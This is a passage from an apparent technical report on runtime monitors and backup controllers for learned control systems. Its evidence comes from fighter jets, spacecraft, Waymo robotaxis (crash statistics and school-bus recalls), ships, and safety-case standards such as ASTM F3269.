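AFRL also states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is an estimate. To measure the actual rate in service, the Air Force would have to compare the saves with the accidents that a working, switched-on system failed to prevent, but the published counts include only the saves.

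F-16s have crashed while their fleets waited for the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two pilots who became disoriented and died in separate F-16 crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing it. In early January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software for that fleet in July and that the two countries were still testing the system in October.

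The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more aircraft types. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Auto GCAS is the only safeguard in this section with a record of routine operation. Because it overrides a human pilot, that record is evidence about monitors, not about learned controllers. The evidence should carry over best where the physics is the same, since a 5 g pull-up works equally well whether a pilot or a neural network caused the dive. The frequency of dangerous dives would not carry over, because a network might fly towards the ground far more often than trained pilots do, and might do so when the system is inactive, such as during landing.

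The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to monitor because it does not move and engineers can map it before the flight. Auto GCAS therefore needs no camera network to find it. Engineers cannot expect the same miss rate from a monitor that has to detect pedestrians or other aircraft.

### Learned controllers in air combat

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks.

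Two pilots sat in the cockpit of the AI-flown fighter jet to monitor the systems and switch between agents, and they could disengage the AI without relying on it. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The officials in charge declined to say how often the AI won.

The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which gives a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake. The X-62A therefore also has a safety trip system, which AFRL describes as the key to rapid testing. The system lets the team change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours without raising a new airworthiness question, which is the practical benefit Simplex is meant to provide.

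By the 3/*n* rule, 21 flights without a takeover put the probability of a takeover below about 14% per flight. Even this loose bound assumes that the same software flew every time, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the trials. The flights are therefore much better evidence that the test arrangement works than that any particular agent is safe.

After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. On 3 May 2024, the X-62A carried the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

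In July 2026, DARPA and the Air Force announced the first flight of an ordinary F-16 with a kit called VENOM, which connects an AI agent to the flight controls and sensors. D'Urso (2026) explains in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged and that the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. Like the X-62A flights, these are supervised trials.

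### Taxiing with a camera

Taxiing is a less demanding task for a learned component, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Boeing worked on an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers. Collins Aerospace and its partners added several different monitors to such a network and reported in 2020 that the combined system kept the aircraft safe in simulation despite defects in the network. The result covers only the defects and scenes they simulated, so it does not establish the monitors' miss rate on real runways.

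### Backup orbits for spacecraft

A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a spacecraft approaching another one keeps moving under gravity after it switches off its thrusters, so a careless shutdown may lead to a collision an hour later. Hobbs and colleagues work out a suitable backup set for a chaser spacecraft that must stay at least a given distance from its target and not run out of fuel.

One option is to wait directly ahead of or behind the target, in the same orbit and at the same speed. The other is to circle the target without using any thrust. Let *x* be the chaser's height above the target and *y* its distance along the orbit. The target takes *τ* seconds to go around the Earth once, and *n* = 2π/*τ*. If the chaser's speed in the *x* direction is *ny*/2 and its speed in the *y* direction is −2*nx*, it will coast around the target on the ellipse

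*x*² + *y*²/4 = *b*²,

and never come closer than *b*. As long as *b* is at least the required distance, the chaser can stay there without using fuel.

For an orbit of 90 minutes, *n* is about 0.00116 per second. A chaser 300 metres ahead of its target and level with it needs a vertical speed of 0.17 metres per second to enter the ellipse with *b* = 150 metres. Under the same equations, an error of one centimetre per second in the speed along the orbit moves the ellipse by about 160 metres every revolution. Within a few revolutions, the chaser could pass very close to the target. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that steers the spacecraft back towards a safe orbit if it starts to drift.

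This example is a mathematical model. Hamilton and colleagues found in simulated docking experiments that some controllers came to depend on their safety filter. Neither provides measurements from orbit.

### Astrobee on the space station

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to move a free-flying robot in space, which the controller's developers believe was a first. The robot was one of NASA's Astrobees, fan-propelled cubes about 30 centimetres wide that fly inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

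The researchers trained the controller entirely in simulation, with random target positions and, in some runs, a random mass. The controller uses the robot's speeds and its distance from the target position and orientation to calculate the force and torque to apply. It replaced only the standard controller in the robot's software. Before the flight, the researchers tested it in two simulators and on a real Astrobee gliding on air over a granite table.

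In its roughly seven minutes on the station, the controller made eight manoeuvres. It left the dock, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and then tried to dock. On this first attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the robot's error detection switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground team had lost the signal.

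This was a real Simplex intervention with a learned controller, which is rare in the published evidence. But a single successful switch gives almost no information about reliability, because a backup that failed 95% of the time would still pass such a test 5% of the time. The cause of the fault is also unknown, though Chapin and colleagues suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The standard controller used as the backup relies on the same estimate, so if they are right, a larger error could have disrupted it too.

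The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one. In simulation, it overshot the target position on leaving the dock and turned noticeably off course. On the station, it again did worse than the simulated standard controller, but stayed within the limits for success. The laboratory's press release, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), states that the algorithms performed "flawlessly", but the researchers' own paper reports a failed docking.

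### The InnoCube satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, report that a neural network turned the satellite to a chosen orientation on 30 October 2025, the first time an AI-based controller had been shown to do this in orbit. The network is small, with three layers of 64 neurons. Once a second, it commands three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction.

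On the InnoCube satellite, a monitor called the Safety Cage runs in parallel with the controller. It sets limits of 1,500, 1,500 and 700 revolutions per minute for the wheels on the three axes, and 20 degrees per second for the satellite's rotation. If a value exceeds its limit, the monitor disables the controller and sends no commands to the actuators until an operator resets the system. Sending no commands is a safe backup for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles, but it would not be safe for a chaser spacecraft near its target.

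The satellite needs a limit on rotation as well as the limits on wheel speed. Based on the moments of inertia that Djebko and colleagues give, a wheel that speeds up from rest to 1,500 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. On the third axis, around which the slim satellite turns most easily, even 700 revolutions per minute produce about 24 degrees per second, which exceeds the rotation limit.

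The first manoeuvre took 114 seconds to bring the error below 1 degree on every axis, and the network then held it there for another 276 seconds. The researchers had tightened the safety limits after training this version, so they trained it further, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second. The new version therefore had a reason to stay well away from the limit at which the monitor would intervene. In December, they ran it in sessions of up to 15 minutes and gave the satellite's ordinary controller the same tasks:

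| Task | Network settled within 1 degree | Time in orbit | Time in simulation | Ordinary controller settled within 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, mostly identical | 7 of 7 | 44–96 seconds | 14–38 seconds | 3 of 7 |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 52–124 seconds | 26–66 seconds | 2 of 6 |

The comparison favours the network because the ordinary controller's designers had not aimed for this accuracy. The satellite's main mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees. The network also commanded the wheels more aggressively.

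In orbit, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and the speed sensor readings occasionally jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The training simulation included neither fault. The network still reached its target every time, but took up to nearly four times as long as in simulation. The simulation therefore predicted the final accuracy well but the turn time poorly, which could matter a great deal for a spacecraft that had to turn quickly to avoid something.

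The error measurements also have a weakness. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the researchers calculated its orientation by adding up the gyroscope's readings. The controller used the same readings, so a slow drift in the gyroscope would not have shown up as an error.

The first test took place during a live radio contact, but the December sessions could run from stored commands without one, so they relied more on the Safety Cage and the time limit for supervision. The Safety Cage never intervened, which is a good sign for the controller but leaves the monitor untested in orbit. The report describes 16 manoeuvres in detail. With no interventions in those 16, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 19% on the probability of an intervention per manoeuvre.

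## Evidence from road vehicles and vessels

Most operating evidence about learned controllers comes from driverless taxis. Waymo's cars, whose software relies heavily on learned components, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in routine service, so they also encountered situations that no test team had chosen. No comparable record exists at sea, where the evidence comes from short trials and simulations.

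### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The numbers of crashes in this table follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
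| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

The lowest rate is based on only three serious crashes, so chance affects it strongly. Waymo uses exact Poisson confidence intervals, which contain every average number of crashes that would make the observed count reasonably likely. For a count of three, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true rate could be between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, but even the upper end is 85% below the benchmark. For crashes with any injury, the interval is proportionally narrower, from 0.58 to 0.78.

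Missing police reports could also affect the lowest rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a report confirms the injury, and lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would raise the rate by two thirds.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, and leaves out freeways. Waymo then weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark rate for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco (0.39 per million miles) as in Phoenix (0.10).

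For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

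The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo knows only the mileage of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

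The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. It divided crashes into 11 types. Injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and no crash type was significantly more frequent than its benchmark.

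By June 2026, with almost five times the mileage, the reduction was still 96% for intersection crashes but only 48% for rear-end collisions. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain part of the difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that the company probably could not have prevented most of them.

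The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Results varied between cities, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

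This analysis is independent of Waymo, but it relies on the company's own mileage data and original crash reports. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate meaningful crash rates for them.

### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, notes that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This does not undermine the comparison, because the benchmark already excludes freeways, but the result provides little evidence about freeway driving.

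Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so a crash during those miles cannot injure anyone inside. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that airbags can deploy in an empty car too. Airbags in Waymo's cars deployed 0.05 times per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 1.06, so empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction.

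Liu also wants an unbiased analysis based on raw data. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data, and IIHS has since used the public crash reports for the independent study. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that the record leaves out how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo answers that the German company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice, but outsiders cannot learn from such an audit how many crashes the remote staff prevented.

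Frequent software changes are a more serious problem. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a new version may be much worse than the old one. Waymo combines data from all versions to have enough, and relies on tests before each release to show that the new version is safe. The results have been stable so far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% over 271.3 million. This stability is evidence that Waymo's release process has worked so far, but it cannot rule out a bad update in the future.

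The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, to measure the effect on present traffic. Impact NYC instead compared them with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) rejects that finding. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

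### Deaths

Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the time the fleet had driven 127 million miles. In one crash, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars, including a Waymo, at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divides Waymo's miles by the deaths in crashes involving its cars and gets 64 million miles per death, worse than the US average of about 80 million. The Argument objects that this calculation counts a whole death against Waymo whenever one of its cars is involved, while the national figure divides each death among all the vehicles in the crash. By its estimate, human drivers cover 56 million miles per involvement in a fatal crash, so Waymo's rate is slightly better. Koopman instead divides each death among the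 vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are too few for any of these calculations to settle the question. The exact Poisson interval runs from about 18 million to 520 million miles per fatal crash, so the true rate could be about three times the human rate of one per 56 million miles, or about one-ninth of it. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone, and includes them in its serious-injury category. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

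The count also depends on events a car may be unable to influence. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest data. Raifman's method would count this death against Waymo even if its car had done nothing wrong.

### Why crash rates do not measure the monitors

A crash rate describes the whole vehicle after every safeguard has acted. In the terms of the residual-risk formula, it is roughly the rate of dangerous commands *r* multiplied by the share *m* that the safeguards miss. Waymo's rate of one serious crash in about 100 million miles could come from very different combinations:

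| Dangerous commands by the learned driver | Share that the safeguards miss | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million miles | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million miles |
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million miles |

A fault that disabled all the safeguards would raise the crash rate tenfold if they had been preventing 90% of potential crashes, and a thousandfold if they had been preventing 99.9%. Waymo's public safety data include crashes and miles driven but not the number of interventions, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. The data are therefore good evidence that the complete system has worked well, but almost no evidence of how well any individual monitor works.

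### The school-bus failures

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this to a software feature that keeps the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

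The first known case occurred on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stopped the software from ranking this feature above waiting for the bus. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined, although the district reported five incidents in November after the company said it had updated the software.

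Another failure followed on 12 January 2026, with a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The school district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

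On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the update complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

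A monitor that checks only for collisions would have allowed the cars to pass, because driving slowly past a bus keeps the car in the safe set for collisions if the road beside the bus is clear. Waymo reported that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions were fully working as the cars passed the buses. The law is stricter because a child may step out from behind the bus at any moment. A monitor enforces this legal requirement only if an engineer has written it as a rule, such as "do not move until the bus has retracted its stop arm and switched off its lights", and ranked it above the rule about priority vehicles.

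Even then, the monitor must determine whether the signals are active. If it had relied on the remote assistant's answer on 12 January, it too would have released the car. A stricter monitor could release the car only when both the assistant and the car's cameras indicate that the signals are off, but the car would then sometimes wait behind a bus unnecessarily.

The choice of requirement also matters in judging a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old ran into the road from between two cars near a school. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 miles per hour, though a 15-mile-per-hour zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. NHTSA opened an investigation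 into whether the car had been cautious enough (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

On a street lined with parked cars, a monitor that accounts only for visible obstacles would not slow a car below the speed limit, but one that allows for a hidden child would. If a child could appear 3 metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it can stop in time only from about 11 miles per hour or less. Applying that assumption beside every parked car would make city driving extremely slow, so engineers have to decide where it is justified. Streets around a school in the morning are an obvious candidate.

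### Keeping cars away from hazards they cannot handle

Two later recalls concerned software that might drive into a hazard. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo driving systems that might slow down for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo systems that might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed.

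Waymo had no complete software fix for either problem when it reported them. As a temporary measure, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and later restricted freeway driving. These measures reduce exposure to the hazard, which is one of the three factors in Kodiak's risk calculation, but they don't make the car better at dealing with it. They also don't require a detector for water or road works. But a sudden storm or an unannounced closure can still put a car in the situation the restriction was meant to avoid.

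### The Cruise crash

A backup manoeuvre can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Zipper describes how the taxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise and concluded that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

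Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. But this car had a person underneath it, so any movement was dangerous and it should have stayed where it was. Outward-facing sensors may not detect a person under the car, so the software can treat contact with a pedestrian as a reason not to move until someone has checked underneath.

Such cases are easy to miss when engineers measure *b*, the probability that the backup fails. In an invented example, pulling over fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary takeovers, but in half of those that follow a collision with a pedestrian. If one takeover in 1,000 follows such a collision, *b* is about 6 in 10,000. Tests in ordinary traffic would give 1 in 10,000 and miss about five sixths of the risk.

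A rule that the car should always stay where it is would create other dangers. When a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. If a whole fleet stops in response to the same event, it could block fire engines and ambulances. An estimate of *b* from single cars would not include that risk.

### DARPA's ground and underwater trials

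Waymo does not publish separate results for its safeguards, whereas DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme set out to test safeguards directly. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the programme's first 18 months. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. The researchers first calculated the circumstances in which a learned component could cause unsafe behaviour, then confirmed them in simulation.

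In the physical trial, the vehicle had to follow a planned path and drive around obstacles. To help it recognise obstacles, a learned component sorted lidar points into "ground" and "not ground". The team had verified some of this component's mathematical properties. HRL's tools also included a monitor that measures how far the real system departs from the model used in the safety proofs. DARPA reports a significant improvement over a baseline system, but gives no number of runs, failure rate or false-alarm rate. The trial therefore shows that the tools can work together on a real vehicle, but it does not support any estimate of *m*.

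Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor. The vehicle used learning for perception and control, and had no map of the area. DARPA reports that it navigated safely with only basic guidance, used much less time and energy, and did in one mission what would typically have taken several. DARPA again gives no measured rates. Neema, the programme's manager, said that important work remained before anyone could use the technologies in the real world.

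Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors that use conformal prediction to estimate how far a network's output can be trusted. The project aimed for monitors that miss very few problems and raise few false alarms. Its demonstration example is a small mobile robot that moves like an underwater vehicle and carries sonar and lidar. The robot is useful for developing software but cannot reproduce currents or murky water.

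### What changes at sea

Waymo's cars can get help from a remote assistant, but an underwater vehicle usually cannot, because radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, and sound carries little data and takes about two seconds to travel 3 kilometres. The monitor and backup therefore have to handle most problems without remote help.

Stopping is not a safe condition either. An underwater vehicle that steers with fins loses control when it loses speed, and a current can carry it into the structure it is inspecting. Many underwater vehicles are slightly buoyant, so they float upwards if the power fails, but that is safe only if there is no ship or ice above. A ship that stops 500 metres from rocks, in a current of 1 metre per second towards them, will hit them in about eight minutes. The backup set has to account for the current, the depth and nearby traffic as they change.

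Ships also respond far more slowly than cars. A ship travelling at 8 metres per second (about 16 knots) that can decelerate at 0.02 m/s² would need 1,600 metres and 400 seconds to stop, compared with 40 metres and 4 seconds for the car in the earlier examples. The ship's monitor therefore has more time to calculate. During a ten-second check, the ship would cover 5% of its stopping distance, while the car would cover five times its stopping distance.

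The disadvantage is that the monitor has to predict much further ahead. In 400 seconds, another vessel at the same speed can travel 3.2 kilometres in any direction. A monitor that allowed for every possible course would intervene almost constantly in busy waters.

A simpler check assumes that both vessels keep their course and speed, and calculates how close they will come. Let the other vessel be *x* metres east and *y* metres north of the ship, and let *u* and *v* be its eastward and northward speeds relative to the ship. The time until they are closest is

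*t* = −(*xu* + *yv*)/(*u*² + *v*²).

Suppose the ship is heading north and the other vessel is 1,600 metres east and 1,600 metres north of it, heading west at the same 8 metres per second. Then *u* and *v* are both −8, *t* is 200 seconds, and the vessels will collide. This starting position is also the last from which the ship could stop before the crossing point. If the sensors underestimate the other vessel's speed by 10%, the formula predicts that the two will pass about 120 metres apart, so a monitor that intervenes only when the predicted distance is below 100 metres would not act.

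The assumption about steady courses also fails when the other vessel turns. A monitor can make better predictions by assuming that other crews follow the international collision regulations, but its guarantee then holds only if they do. It must also check that its own ship follows the regulations, because a turn that avoids one vessel may still break them and confuse another vessel's crew.

Most research on learned collision avoidance for surface vessels has been done in simulation. The simulated traffic usually follows rules that the researchers chose, so the results show little about how often real crews break those rules or how a monitor would perform when they do.

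## Safety cases, standards and regulators

Crash records, simulations, proofs and monitor tests each support only part of the judgement that a vehicle is safe enough. A safety case, also called an assurance case, joins them into one argument that the vehicle is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Several new rules for vehicles require such an argument instead of a fixed test, while aviation still combines numerical targets with detailed rules for development.

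### A short safety case

Take an invented driverless shuttle with a learned controller, a monitor and a backup that brakes. The top claim is that the shuttle, on its mapped city route and in dry weather, causes at most one fatal collision in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The developer divides this into five sub-claims, using the figures from the earlier fault tree:

| Sub-claim | Evidence before release | What to check in operation |
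|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller gives a deadly command at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour | 43,000 test hours without one | Software version, traffic, number of interventions |
| 2. The monitor and backup together fail to stop at most 1 in 1,000 of these commands | 3,000 staged dangerous situations without a failure | Braking of at least 5 m/s², reaction within 0.3 seconds, working sensors |
| 3. Faults in the brakes, steering and power cause at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal collisions per hour | Component tests and fault analysis | Wear and maintenance |
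| 4. The shuttle stays on its route and stops service in rain | Tests of positioning and rain detection | Position and weather |
| 5. The monitor's rules cover every serious hazard on the route | Hazard analysis, review of traffic law, searches in simulation | Near misses, complaints, changes to the road |

The first three sub-claims combine to give the target: 7 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ + 3 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. The last two have no rates, but the first three depend on them. Sub-claim 5 is the hardest to support, because no test can show that a list of hazards is complete.

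The reasoning in a safety case needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. The 3,000 staged situations support sub-claim 2 only if they resemble the dangers the controller creates in service, including those where one fault affects both the controller and the monitor. The developer must state that assumption in the case and support it, for instance by showing that the controller and monitor use separate sensors.

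Numerical sub-claims let the developer notice an error before anyone gets hurt. If the fleet drives 100,000 hours a month, sub-claim 1 allows about seven deadly commands a month. Suppose the monitor blocks 15 commands in one month, and simulated replays confirm that each would have killed someone. If sub-claim 1 were true, the chance of seeing 15 or more would be below 1%, so the developer should withdraw the sub-claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in this way.

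An accident can reopen a claim by itself. According to sub-claims 1 and 2, the safeguards should let a deadly command through about once in 12 years. Suppose that in the first month a shuttle drives into a parked trailer at sunrise, because glare blinded the cameras of both the controller and the monitor. The chance of any such failure in one month was supposed to be 0.7%. The developer then has to:

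1. Find the claim or assumption that the accident contradicts, here the assumption that the monitor can see when the controller cannot.
2. Treat sub-claim 2 and the top claim as unsupported.
3. Stop the service, or restrict it to conditions that the remaining evidence covers, such as the hours when the sun is high.
4. Correct the fault, test again, and check which older evidence still applies to the new version.

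Waymo's school-bus incidents contradicted a claim like sub-claim 5, because the cars broke a safety rule that collision tests did not cover.

A safety case can also go wrong because its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer independent of the developer can reduce this risk by looking for reasons why each claim might be false.

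### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the monitor-and-backup design into requirements for unmanned aircraft. It applies to aircraft containing a "complex function", meaning a component not developed to accepted aviation practices. The complex function can be a neural network, a part bought from the car industry or, in the standard's example of a ground-collision system, the pilot.

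F3269 requires strict verification of the components that guard the complex function, and much less verification of the complex function itself. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers first work out which assurance level the complex function would need, and the monitor, switch and backup must then meet that level. If a neural network's failure could destroy the aircraft, those three components need level A, the strictest in aviation. One aim of the 2021 revision was to let developers update the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

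The main requirements are:

- An input manager checks data before the monitor or backup uses them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another and with known models of behaviour.
- The designer measures every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and sets the monitor's threshold early enough to allow for them.
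- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at any time, and switching must not disturb the aircraft dangerously.
- The system detects and handles failures of the monitor, switch and backup themselves.
- The aircraft uses the system only in conditions that at least one monitor and at least one backup cover.

To find those conditions, the designer lists the conditions that at least one backup can handle and the conditions in which at least one monitor is reliable, then keeps the overlap. Suppose an operator wants to fly a drone at heights of 10 to 120 metres in winds of up to 15 metres per second. The drone's parachute works in all these winds but needs at least 30 metres of height. Its automatic landing works from any height in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The drone's monitor is reliable in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The overlap contains all heights in winds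 of up to 10 metres per second, but only heights of 30 metres or more in winds between 10 and 12. The designer must forbid flight in the remaining conditions or add another monitor or backup.

The overlap alone is not quite enough, because a monitor might detect a fault too late for the only backup available there to work. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable backup.

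F3269 sets no maximum rate for missed detections or false alarms. It recommends, but does not require, that designers choose their own acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent frequent switching, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### Whether the burden only moves

Critics can object that this approach moves the hard problem instead of solving it. The monitor can be no more reliable than its sensors, and it enforces only the limits that somebody thought to specify.

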